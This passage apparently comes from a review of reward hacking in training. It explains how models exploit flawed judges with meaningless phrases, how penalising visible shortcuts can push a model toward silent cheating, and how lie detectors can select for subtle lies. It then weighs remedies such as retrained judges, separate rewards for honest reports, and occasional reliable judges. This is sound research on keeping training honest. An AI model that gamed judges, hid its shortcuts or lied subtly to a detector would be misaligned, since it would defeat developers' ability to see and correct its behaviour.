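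A developer who discovers a trick can train the judge to reject it. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review did this with meaningless phrases that had fooled a judge. The average number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A phrase that passes 31% of the time wouldn't help a model whose honest answers usually pass, but it could still be the best option on very hard problems.

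Penalizing cheating can make it harder to see. Suppose a model sometimes mentions in its written reasoning that it is taking a shortcut, and a developer penalizes it each time. The penalty doesn't reduce the reward for shortcuts the model leaves unmentioned. If the judge passes 95% of answers that cheat silently and 90% of compliant answers, training will still favour silent cheating. The developer will see fewer mentions of shortcuts, even if the model is taking more of them.

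A lie detector has a similar weakness if it catches some lies more easily than others. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 on average, while a lie earns 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if the detector catches it. The detector catches 80% of clumsy lies and 20% of subtle ones, so clumsy lies earn 0.2 on average and subtle lies earn 0.8. Training will replace clumsy lies with subtle ones. If nearly all the lies were clumsy before training, a test at that point would have shown the detector catching almost 80% of them. A detector that caught half of the subtle lies would reduce their average reward to 0.5, and honest answers would earn the most. The result depends on the lies the detector is worst at catching, so a high average catch rate doesn't ensure that training favors honesty.

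The developer could instead reward a model separately for accurately reporting what it did, and never let the report affect the reward for the answer. Admitting a shortcut would then not lower the model's reward, so even a small reward for accurate reports would favour honesty about cheating. Cheating would still earn as much reward as before, but the developer would be more likely to learn about it and could fix the judge. The developer would need some way to check the reports at least part of the time, because the model would have no reason to be honest if a false denial earned as much as a true admission.

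Occasional verdicts from a fully reliable judge can also help. Egashira and colleagues used one for every tenth training step and the flawed checker for the others. This was enough when the flaw had only limited the model's improvement. When the flaw had caused a collapse, they had to use the reliable judge for every second step to prevent it. In most cases the model still learned the trick and used it alongside correct work. The model would probably get worse again if the reliable judge were removed.

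None of these remedies shows whether the judge still rewards compliance after the model has changed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. In the example of the judge that was 93.5% accurate, the developer would also need separate pass rates for honest failures and cheats. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about five cheats, too few to tell whether they pass more often than compliant answers. With 400 of each, a difference of 5 points would be about 2.7 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. Collecting 400 cheats at random would take about 80,000 answers, so writing some deliberately or searching for them takes less work. The developer would have to repeat the search after training, because the model may have learned cheats that nobody had thought to write.
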